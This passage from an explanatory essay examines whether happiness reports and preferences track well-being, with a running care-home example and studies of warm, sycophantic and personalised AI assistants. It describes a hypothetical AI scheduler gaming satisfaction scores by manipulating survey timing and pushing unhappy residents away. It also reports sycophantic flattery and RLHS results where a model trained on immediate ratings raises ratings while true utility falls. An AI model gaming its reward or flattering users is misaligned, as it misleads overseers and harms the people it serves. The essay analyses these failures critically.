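The 83% depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. In one, an artist could earn $40,000 a year and leave a lasting legacy, or do commercial work for more money and leave none. Benjamin and colleagues report in the working paper that only 3% of answers disagreed when the commercial work paid $42,000, but 17% did when it paid $80,000. Some people will give up a certain amount of happiness for other things, so how often they appear to do so depends on how much they would have to give up and what they would get in return.

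Benjamin and colleagues discuss work by the psychologist Christopher Hsee and others, who interpret similar disagreements as mistakes. They think that, when choosing, people focus too much on things they can count, such as salary, and too little on how they will feel. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about disagreements in their own answers, only 7% said they were mistakes, while 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were thinking of their family and friends, or of long-term goals. The researchers also asked some people which option they would *want* themselves to choose, in case they were predicting that they would give in to temptation. The main results about purpose, family and the other factors were largely the same.

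People can fail to notice their own mistakes, so these answers don't refute Hsee's interpretation, but it fits some cases better than others. In a small follow-up survey, students compared a world with the political and economic freedoms that women have gained in recent decades and a world without them. Some students chose the world they expected to be less happy in, and more of these chose the world with the freedoms than the one without. It would be odd to explain that choice as paying too much attention to something they could count.

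The choices were hypothetical, and asking people both questions may have encouraged some to answer them differently. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when separate groups answered them.

### A choice with consequences

Benjamin (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, studied a real choice with lasting consequences. American medical students in their final year rank the hospital programmes where they would like to train for the next three to seven years. The matching system that assigns the places is designed to give them almost no reason to rank programmes dishonestly. Shortly after the ranking deadline, 561 students from 23 medical schools reported how they had ranked their top four programmes. They also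 rated each one from 1 to 100 on how happy they expected to be there and on features such as its prestige.

The study estimated how much weight each feature carried in the students' rankings and in their expectations of happiness and satisfaction.

| Feature of the programme | Ranking | Happiness on a typical day there | Life satisfaction while there | Happiness over the rest of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
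| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Future career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Appeal to spouse or partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Sense that life is worthwhile | 4.4 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The weights come from a version of the noisy-choice formula that handles rankings. All else equal, ten extra points of prestige for a programme multiply the odds that a student ranks it above another by exp(0.25), or about 1.28, but don't change the odds that the student expects to be happier in that programme on a typical day.

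Most of the difference remains after accounting for the possibility that students put up with a few hard years in exchange for a happier career. The last column combines the happiness that students expected in four periods covering the rest of their lives, and Benjamin weighted the periods to predict the rankings as well as possible. Prestige and the partner's wishes still carry far less weight there than in the rankings.

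Only about 18% of the students who received the survey completed it, and they may not be typical. Students also often gave the higher rank to whichever of two programmes they expected to be happier in. Rankings and expected happiness can favour the same programme, even if they give different weights to its features, when it is better in most respects. But a system that replaced the students' rankings with their expected daily happiness would give social life too much weight by their standards, and would almost ignore whether their partners wanted to live in the area.

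Life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than happiness did. The earlier surveys had a similar result, with choices in the Denver sample matching expected life satisfaction 89% of the time and expected happiness 83%. People can take their goals into account when they judge how satisfied they would be with their lives, but they have less reason to when they predict their mood on a typical day. Ana's surveys ask about satisfaction, so they may be a somewhat better guide to what people want than a record of their moods, though survey answers have their own problems.

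### When feeling could be the standard

These studies make it hard to argue that people seek only good feelings, but one could still hold that good feelings are what is good for people. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) asks what the "separate value judgment" would have to show before an observer could say that a person had chosen wrongly.

The measurement would have to capture everything the person feels. A colonoscopy patient who reports only pain may also feel fear, hope or curiosity. The episode would also have to leave the rest of the person's life unchanged, because otherwise its total would leave out some of its effects. Read could not think of an episode that meets this condition, and he says a painful colonoscopy certainly doesn't.

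Kahneman used to tell a story about a man who was enjoying a recording of a symphony until a terrible screech at the end. The man said the screech had ruined the experience. Kahneman thought it had ruined only his memory, because he had already enjoyed nearly all of the music. Read points out that the man will go on remembering the screech, and that remembering is also an experience. This is a good objection to ignoring remembered utility. Some memories last for decades, so an episode's total should include how it feels to look back on it. If Tomas moved and then thought about his old house every evening, how he felt while doing so would count toward the total for the move.

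Even a perfect record of how a life felt might leave out something that matters. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, or at least the van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master his craft and got nothing for it. His experiences may have been worse in total than those of an ordinary contented person, yet he might have preferred his own life. Someone who thinks only feelings count has to say he would have been wrong. That position is consistent, but the record can't support it, because someone who rejects it could accept every number in the record.

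Kahneman's own views changed over the years, as Read notes. By 2011, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman had given up the idea that well-being consists only of how people feel from moment to moment, because the goals people set for themselves matter too much to them. He didn't think people's judgements about their lives were enough on their own either, and he argued for a hybrid view that counts both, without giving a formula for combining them.

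The system could ask Tomas the two questions Benjamin and colleagues asked: where he thinks he would be happier, and where he would choose to live. If he says "home" to both, his choice may rest on a forecast of his own happiness, and the residents' reports are a reason to check it. But suppose he says he would probably be happier in the residence and wants to stay at home anyway. He may want to keep the house where he raised Ana, or to leave her the money the residence would cost. The residents' reports would then only confirm what he already believes, and Ana could no longer explain his choice by saying he doesn't know how pleasant the residence is.

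## What do reports of experience measure?

The averages in Ana's surveys, 7.5 for residents and 6 for people living alone, come from numbers people picked on a form. Several things happen before someone picks a number. Suppose a resident named Irena ticks 7.

| Step | What happens | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Irena lives through some weeks in the residence | Sampling error: the survey reaches her in an unusual week |
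| Memory | She thinks back over those weeks | Recall bias, such as giving too much weight to the worst and latest moments |
| Judgement | She forms an overall view of her life | Focusing: her mood, or whatever the question brings to mind, counts for too much |
| Choosing a point | She decides that her view amounts to a 7 | Scale use: someone who feels the same might tick 8 |
| Averaging | A researcher averages everyone's numbers | Aggregation error: the steps may not be equal, and some people never answered |

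A larger sample reduces the first error but not an error that pushes most people's answers in the same direction, as with written accounts of life in a residence.

### Three ways of asking

In experience sampling, researchers prompt people several times a day to record what they are doing and how they feel at that moment, so the reports depend little on memory. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used 1.7 million such reports from 33,391 employed American adults, about 52 per person. The method is expensive and tiresome for participants, and it rarely captures brief events, such as a quarrel at breakfast.

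*A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) proposed the day reconstruction method as a cheaper substitute for experience sampling. Participants divide the previous day into episodes. For each episode, they record what they were doing and who they were with, and rate 12 feelings from 0 to 6. Going through the day episode by episode should bring back particular memories, so that people rely less on general beliefs about their lives. The 909 employed women in the main analysis listed about 14 episodes each.

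Life-satisfaction questions are about a person's life overall rather than particular episodes. The standard international wording, given in *Life satisfaction and sustainability*, ends "how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. According to *SEMA3*, a paper about software for daily surveys, people draw on fairly stable beliefs to answer general questions like this one, and on current experience to answer questions about the present moment.

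How much people say they enjoy an activity in general can differ greatly from how they report feeling during it on a particular day. In older studies, people who were asked how much they enjoyed various activities in general rated time with their children highest. When the women in the 2004 study reconstructed a particular day, their positive feelings while looking after their children averaged 3.86 out of 6, only a little above housework (3.73) and paid work (3.62). Similarly, Irena may sincerely say that she enjoys company at meals, even though she didn't enjoy listening to complaints about the soup at dinner last night.

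The women's life circumstances were also more closely related to their satisfaction than to their feelings. Household income (on a logarithmic scale) had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with net mood (positive feelings minus negative ones). Married women were slightly more satisfied than divorced women, but divorced women reported slightly more positive feelings. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues argue that this happens because a question about life as a whole reminds someone that she is rich or divorced, while on an ordinary afternoon she is mostly thinking about other things.

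Where someone lives is also a circumstance. When Irena fills in the form, she may remember that she is safe and that somebody will come if she falls, though she seldom thinks of this while doing the crossword. The 1.5-point gap in Ana's surveys may therefore overstate how much better life in the residence feels. Forecasts have a similar weakness because Tomas will probably think about what would change if he moved and forget how much would stay the same. For this reason, *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) considers using day reconstruction instead of stated preferences.

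Who the women were with made more difference to their feelings than their income did. Their positive feelings averaged 4.36 with friends, 3.52 with the boss and 3.41 alone. So it might be more useful to know how many hours Tomas would spend alone in each place than how satisfied the residents are. But the women's average age was 38, and some men of 82 like being alone.

Two measures of feeling can also disagree. In 2010, Kahneman and Deaton reported that happiness rose with income and then flattened between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth found no plateau, and in his data each doubling of income went with about the same gain in well-being. A joint reanalysis by Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), *Income and emotional well-being*, found that the flattening occurs only among the least happy 20% of people, a group the average had hidden. Similarly, residents could average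 7.5 with a fifth of them at 4, if the others averaged about 8.4.

The evidence that day reconstruction captures what people felt at the time is encouraging but indirect. In the 2004 study, tiredness fell from the morning until around midday and then rose again, as it had in an earlier experience-sampling study of different people. Few people would guess that pattern, so the women in the study were probably remembering their day rather than inventing it. But two groups can have matching averages even if many individuals misremember. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method* used both methods on the same moments and found that agreement varied considerably with the kind of analysis.

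### The same 7 after an illness

Suppose Irena rated her life 7 before a stroke, 4 a month after it, and 7 again a year later, although she still can't walk without a frame. Two explanations fit these ratings. Her feelings may have recovered, which would be adaptation. Or she may still feel worse than she did before the stroke but have changed her idea of what a 7 is, because she now compares herself with other patients from the stroke ward instead of friends who went dancing.

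Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues tested a similar idea about income, which they call the aspiration treadmill. If the rich have more pleasure but also need more of it to be satisfied, income should be more closely related to daily feelings than to satisfaction. The researchers were surprised to find the opposite. This is evidence that changing standards aren't the main reason income matters so little to satisfaction, but it doesn't show what happens after a stroke. Changing standards may also affect ratings of feelings, since a person's idea of being "very much" tired can change.

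A researcher could ask Irena to rate her old life again, using the scale as she now understands it. If she gives it a 9 but gave it a 7 at the time, either her standards have dropped or she now remembers that life as better than it was. The researcher could also ask questions that depend less on her standards, such as how many nights last week pain woke her. If she sleeps well, sees her friends and reports good moods during the day, recovery is the more likely explanation.

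Ana's comparison has the same problem, even when no one has had a stroke. Residents eat with people frailer than they are, and may judge their own lives more generously as a result. That could raise their scores even if their days felt no better than they had at home.

### Two people's 7s

Giving everyone the same satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 doesn't guarantee that one person's utilities can be compared with another's, because people may use the numbers differently. Irena may give a 10 to a small pleasure like a decent cup of tea, while Tomas may never give anything more than 8.

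These habits seriously distort a comparison of large groups only if they are more common in one group than the other. For example, if only residents add a point because a care worker is waiting to collect the form, the real gap in Ana's surveys is half a point.

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues argue that their respondents used the scales in much the same way, because the results make sense. Women who slept six hours or less a night reported being more tired at every hour of the day than those who slept seven or more. Women under 30 reported being much more tired than older women at the start of the day but about equally tired by midday. The second result is better evidence, because the gap should have lasted all day if young women simply gave higher numbers for the same tiredness. People also broadly agree on what is enjoyable. When 69 other women ranked activities by enjoyment, their agreement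 was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers note is slightly higher than for economists ranking journals.

The numbers are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary. But this doesn't show that residents and people living alone use a *satisfaction* scale in the same way, and the researchers expected reports of satisfaction to depend more on standards of comparison than reports of feelings do.

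### Stretching the scale

Even if everyone used the answers in the same way, we couldn't tell from the order of the answers alone which group is happier on average. Suppose 100 people in each group choose one of three answers. The usual method scores these 1, 2 and 3, which assumes that the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is as big as the step from the lowest answer to "pretty happy". In the last column, "very happy" scores 5 instead of 3.

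| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | Average with scores 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | 5 | 70 | 25 | 2.20 | 2.70 |
| Home | 25 | 40 | 35 | 2.10 | 2.80 |

The ranking has reversed, even though nobody has changed an answer and "very happy" is still the best answer. The two groups tie when "very happy" scores 4, so home comes out ahead whenever the gap between the top two answers is more than twice the gap between the bottom two. The answers contain no information about the size of these gaps.

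Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that the problem is general. Ordered answers alone can establish which of two groups is happier on average only under conditions so strong that real data are unlikely ever to meet them. One reason is that people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. Researchers therefore often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve and estimate its average and spread. According to Bond and Lang, even this establishes the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread.

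To see why, suppose that happiness among residents follows a bell curve with an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and that at home the figures are 6 and 2. Now replace each level of happiness $h$ with $e^{ch}$, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale, more so as $c$ grows. For a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new average is

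$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

When $c = 1$, the exponent is 7.5 + 0.5 = 8 for the residence and 6 + 2 = 8 for home, so the groups tie. For any larger $c$, home is ahead because its wider spread includes more very happy people. If the residents had the wider spread instead, stretching the bottom of the scale could put home ahead.

In a working paper, Bond and Lang apply this reasoning to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None of these findings follows from the ranking of the answers alone.

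Defenders of the scales can reply that some ways of stretching them are hard to believe. With $c$ at 1, each step up the scale is about 2.7 times as big as the one before, so the step from 8 to 9 is about 400 times as big as the step from 2 to 3, and few people who tick 9 can mean that. But reversing the three-answer table only required one step to be more than twice as big as the other, which nobody could rule out by inspection. A sensible researcher would work out how much stretching it takes to reverse a result, and trust the result more if it takes more. For Ana's surveys, this calculation requires the number of people who gave each answer as well as the two averages.

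### What people have in mind

It is also unclear which period of life, and whose life, an answer describes. In the second of two surveys for *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (2021), Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked 1,497 American adults five questions about well-being. After each question, respondents divided 100 points among periods of time, and another 100 among themselves, their family and wider circles, to show which periods and people they thought the question was about.

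When asked how happy they felt yesterday, respondents put 88% of the weight on the past week. For the other four questions, including the usual ones about happiness and life satisfaction, they put only 47–58% on the past week. Most of the rest went to earlier periods, with 11–14% on the future. People aged 18 to 35 put about ten percentage points more on the past week than people over 55, so a survey that compares the two age groups is partly comparing answers that give different weight to each period of life.

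The respondents' answers were also partly about other people. They put 72% of the weight on themselves when rating life satisfaction and 77% when rating happiness. Irena's 7 may therefore include her relief that her daughter has stopped worrying about her. A system that added up the satisfaction of parents and children to choose a care plan would count that relief twice.

People may not know how they reached an answer. The 3,040 respondents in the first survey took a median of 12.6 seconds to read and answer the question about well-being, and some may have made up an explanation afterwards. Benjamin and colleagues reply that anyone who uses happiness data already trusts people to look inward and report honestly. Their respondents also reacted sensibly to the wording, since the weight on family rose from 10% to 54% when a question asked about "you and your family" instead of "personal" well-being.

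The first survey also partly supports the scales. People said how much 15 areas of life, such as health and income, had counted in their answers. For the 12 areas that closely matched areas in an earlier study of hypothetical choices, the weights people reported correlated at 0.77 with the weights estimated from the choices. Answers about well-being therefore seem to reflect much of what people care about, though not all of it and not in quite the same proportions.

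### The residents who answered

*Life satisfaction and sustainability* probably makes the best case for Ana's surveys. It argues that people are the only experts on how their own circumstances feel, though not on how a change would affect them, and that the answers of many people in different circumstances can show which conditions make for good lives. On this view, the surveys are a better source of information about the residence than Tomas is.

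The argument works for Tomas only if the people who answered are like him. Suppose that, of 100 older people, 30 would rate life in the residence 7.5 and the other 70 would rate it 5. If only those 30 move in, a survey of residents would average 7.5, though the average for all 100 would be 5.75. Tomas has refused to move, so he is more likely to be one of the 70. This effect is weaker where people move because they had a fall or a bed became free, rather than because they like the idea.

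People also drop out of the survey after moving. Suppose 100 people move in, and a year later 70 of them fill in the form and average 7.5. Another 15 are too unwell to fill it in and would have said 5, and 15 have left and would have said 3. The average for everyone who moved is then 6.45. The claim that most people who moved would not go back also leaves out those who did go back, since they are no longer there to ask. The figure of 6 for people living alone may also be too high, because some of those who were managing worst have already moved out.

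Benjamin and colleagues discuss a related puzzle about places. If people can move freely, somebody should be indifferent between living in one place and living in another. Under strong assumptions, average reported well-being should then be equal everywhere if the reports capture everything people want, but in the United States it isn't. One interpretation is that the reports reflect how pleasant a location is but not what people give up to pay for it. Residents' satisfaction may likewise reflect the garden but not the money they would have left to their children.

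A better study would interview people while they were on the waiting list and follow them after the move, including those who later left. People still waiting for a place would make a fairer comparison group than people who had never applied. Even then, the study would only describe people who had applied, which Tomas hasn't done.

### When the report becomes the target

In all these studies, researchers only recorded the answers. Suppose the company running the residence installs an AI system to schedule activities, meals and surveys, and rewards it for raising the average satisfaction score. The system could improve the food. It could also send out the survey on Sunday evenings, after families have visited, or put a question about feeling safe just before the one about satisfaction. It could encourage the unhappiest residents to look for another home. All of these would raise the score,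 but only the better food is sure to improve the residents' days.

The system doesn't need to intend any deception. It may try hundreds of small changes and keep whichever one raises the score most. Suppose each change has one effect on how residents feel, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and an unrelated effect on how they fill in the form, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both effects follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of any rise in the score that the system should expect to be real is

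$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.1$$

If the winning change raises the score by 0.8, residents' lives have probably improved by about 0.08. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the real improvement would be about 0.72. The danger therefore depends on whether people's answers are easier to change than their lives, and the answer to a single question that takes a few seconds is easy to influence.

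Benjamin and several co-authors have a similar worry about governments. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* quotes their warning that "fetishizing an imperfect measure could be damaging". Their example is gross domestic product, which can rise after a war or a natural disaster. They would like measures of well-being, once researchers understand their limits, to supplement economic ones.

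The company could check the system's work with a measure that isn't used to reward the system, such as occasional day reconstructions run by an outside researcher. This helps only as long as the measure stays out of the reward.

People may also change how they answer. Suppose the system planning Tomas's care asks him every evening to rate his day, and treats a higher rating as success. If he says 5, it asks him what went wrong and messages Ana. After a week or two, he may well start saying 8 to avoid this, even if his days are no better.

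## Does what people prefer in an AI system match how they later fare?

If Tomas's rating of his day can rise while his days stay the same, so can his rating of an AI system. Suppose he tries two chat assistants, one warm and one businesslike, and prefers the warm one after a first conversation. A month later he may like it less, so his early preference would be a poor guide to his later one. Or he may still prefer it but have grown lonelier, and only in that case would his preference conflict with his well-being. Researchers can detect a change of preference by asking people to rate the system again, but to detect a conflict with well-being they also have to measure how people are doing.

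### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he hardly enjoys any more.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether wanting and liking diverge when people talk to an AI system that behaves like a friend. They altered Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The trait here was relationship-seeking, which included joking, claiming to have feelings, and confiding in the user. The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

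In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could see their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later, bringing the total to 3,534. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence.

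After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. They initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Participants found the two about equally helpful throughout. Moderately warm versions did best, and the warmest put some people off.

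This is a difference between early and late preferences. A developer who trained a model on first impressions would overestimate how much people value warmth. Ratings from the last session, after a month, would still have favored the warm versions, but by a smaller margin.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warm ones. People who had used a warm version also reported a 5.8-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but the warm versions did not reliably increase this on average.

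Attachment also grows and novelty fades in a good marriage. Kirk and colleagues reasonably reply that deeper attachment in a healthy relationship brings benefits, whereas their participants felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, especially with the warm versions. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model and some sadness would be normal.

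The researchers also looked at how each person's wanting and liking changed. They found that 23% came to want the model more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. About 68% of participants came to want the model more and about 41% came to like it less, so 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The 23% figure is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Comparing groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When warmth was combined with personal conversations, it was one more for every 11.

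Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Emotional health was the same with the warm and cold versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health did not differ reliably. The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this advantage also shrank over the month. So people preferred the warm versions, although using them for a month was not measurably better or worse for their well-being than using the cold ones.

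The choice of topic came closer to a real conflict between preference and later wellbeing. Participants at first liked personal conversations more than political ones, by 3.9 points, but those who had personal conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. The second trial suggests that this gap arose because political conversations helped. People who talked about politics for a month were doing better than people who had talked to the model once, while people who talked about personal matters were doing about the same as that one-time group. A benefit from discussing politics with a chatbot is surprising, and since this comparison wasn't randomised, it may have another explanation.

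Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading models at the time of the trial, and developers have since released many newer models. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already moderately warm, about a quarter of the way from their unaltered model to their warmest version.

### Following advice without feeling better

People may also prefer an AI system for what it helps them do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious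 problems.

The control group provides a check on these self-reports. GPT-4o gave that group tips about hobbies, and 59.5% said they had followed them. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the share who reported following the advice by 16 percentage points.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. When asked on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better, people who followed it answered about one point higher than people who didn't. But the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies, so it may only show that people who act on suggestions also tend to report improvement.

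The paper's title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being". This is true compared with a chat about hobbies, but the advice may still have served people's preferences. For example, a woman might ask how to tell her brother that she won't lend him any more money. If she follows the advice and he stops speaking to her, she might sleep badly for a fortnight. Her well-being score would fall, but she would have done what she wanted to do and might be glad of it. Someone who asks how to change careers may have to wait a year for the result, and the students who would choose a practical career over a happier one may not have been looking for happiness.

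The researchers asked whether people followed the advice and whether it made them feel better. To find out whether the advice served people's preferences, they would have had to ask what each person was trying to achieve and whether they had achieved it. Following advice is weak evidence of satisfaction, because people sometimes follow advice they later regret. One conversation is also a small intervention, and twenty minutes with a wise friend might not change a general well-being score three weeks later either.

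The trial shows that an AI system can influence what many people do without making them feel better than a casual chat would. A developer would be wrong to treat the 75.6% as a measure of benefit.

### Flattering advice

Some of the strongest evidence that people can prefer AI behavior that is bad for them comes from sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared flattering and non-flattering advice about conflicts with other people. Participants rated the flattering model higher for quality and trust and were more likely to say they would use it again, but they were also less willing to repair the conflict. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), a news report on the version published in *Science*, people judged the two kinds of advice equally objective,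 so they couldn't have allowed for the flattery by trusting it less.

These experiments measured intentions after a conversation, not whether the users were worse off later. Some users may have been right not to apologise. The people most likely to lose out are those on the other side of the quarrel, who never rate the advice. If Ana asks a flattering system whether to insist on the residence, she may give its answer the top rating, but her father would bear the consequences.

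*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed users for longer. In one of its studies, 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, whereas people who picked the challenging assistant tended to say its advice was more objective.

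In another study, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering assistant then reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent about as much time with other people as before.

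Ibrahim and colleagues offer an explanation for the drop in satisfaction. Users of the neutral assistant felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the flattering assistant the gap was only 0.13 points, because the AI made users feel more understood, not because their friends listened less well. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for about two-fifths of the drop.

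Of the results on flattery, this comes closest to showing that people's preferences conflict with their well-being, because most people in one study chose the kind of assistant that made people in the other less satisfied with their social lives. But the two studies had different participants, and the people who like flattery might be the ones it affects least, or most. Finding out would require recording both choices and outcomes for the same people. The effect was also small, and satisfaction with social contact is only one part of well-being. If the explanation is right and flattery mainly raises people's standards, an evening with a friend may feel much the same as before even though they rate it lower.

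*Living with AI Companions* (2026) makes the stronger claim, in its full title, that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". The study followed users over time but did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to AI for that reason. The three-week experiment on flattery found no drop in time spent with others, though three weeks may be too short for one to appear.

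One weakness of random assignment is that it gives people systems they might never have chosen. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. Trials that assign everyone to an assistant may therefore underestimate how much its real users like it. Talking to the AI also made participants more willing to choose it in future, whatever they had first preferred.

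People's preferences can also lead them to systems that help them. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 486 American students access to Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment. They told these students to use it at least twice a week. The students used it on 3.5 days a week on average, so they presumably didn't mind it. After six weeks, they reported more positive feelings than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression and anxiety didn't change reliably.

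The control group had no app, so some of the gain may come from having a daily routine or from expecting to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. Still, the app's designers set out to get students talking to other people, and that plausibly matters more for well-being than how pleasant the chatbot is.

### Advice that uses personal information

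The evidence so far mostly suggests that personalisation does little or nothing to bring users' preferences and well-being closer together. One might expect it to do more, since it is supposed to give users what suits them rather than flatter them.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (September 2026) reported a trial in which 992 people talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had summaries of each person's earlier conversations, and a second group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire. The third group's model started with no information about them.

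People in all three groups felt closer to the model as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made no reliable difference to closeness, regret about what they had shared, or confidence in their own abilities. At first it made people less inclined to take the model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous for an unfamiliar model to have information about them. However, the model with summaries had nothing to summarise on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have been enough to put people off.

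The rising ratings don't necessarily contradict Kirk and colleagues, whose participants gradually lost interest in the warm versions. The ratings cover only five days, and feeling close to a model isn't the same as finding it engaging. The analysis also excluded the roughly one in ten participants who dropped out, and they may have liked the model less. There was no comparison group without AI conversations, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day.

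By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend. None of the main outcomes measured well-being, so whether this was good for them is unknown. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o with access to personal information led to slightly higher well-being at follow-up than GPT-4o without it, but no higher than a chat about hobbies. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier conversations made no difference to emotional or social health.

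### Asking for ratings after the outcome

If early ratings mislead, developers could collect them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing ratings based on foresight, which people give as soon as they receive advice, with ratings based on hindsight. A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant doesn't yet know whether the television it recommended is any good, so the rating depends on how good the customer expects it to be. The assistant can raise that rating by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic about the television, and training rewards both.

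Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and sometimes dangerous for the people concerned, so the method simulates them:

1. The assistant gives its advice, and a real or simulated customer decides what to buy.
2. A separate simulation, which need not see the conversation, works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and only then rates the assistant.
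4. Training rewards the assistant for the later rating.

A false promise now gains the assistant nothing, because it doesn't affect the simulation's report about the television. This holds even if the simulation makes mistakes, as long as they don't depend on what the assistant said. Such mistakes can still do harm, though. If the simulation always predicted that old people would be delighted with care residences, the assistant would have a strong incentive to recommend residences, even though it would have no reason to lie about them.

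Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much hindsight is enough. Suppose the evaluator sees what happens for $N$ steps after the advice, and chooses between two outcomes according to the noisy-choice formula. The part of the future that the evaluator hasn't seen can change the difference in value between the outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

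Here $\bar{r}$ and $\underline{r}$ are the best and worst possible rewards in one step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The limit shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so an evaluator who sees far enough ahead will choose almost as if they had seen everything.

The amount of hindsight needed depends heavily on $\gamma$. Suppose each step is a month and the best and worst months differ by 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the limit is 9 with no extra months of hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 and about 0.05 after 50. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, which suits a person who cares almost as much about next year as about this one, the limit is still about 60 after 50 months. A shopper finds out about a television in a day, but for a decision like Tomas's the guarantee may require years of hindsight.

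Liang and colleagues ran experiments on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, true utility was −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and evaluators. When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings gave a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

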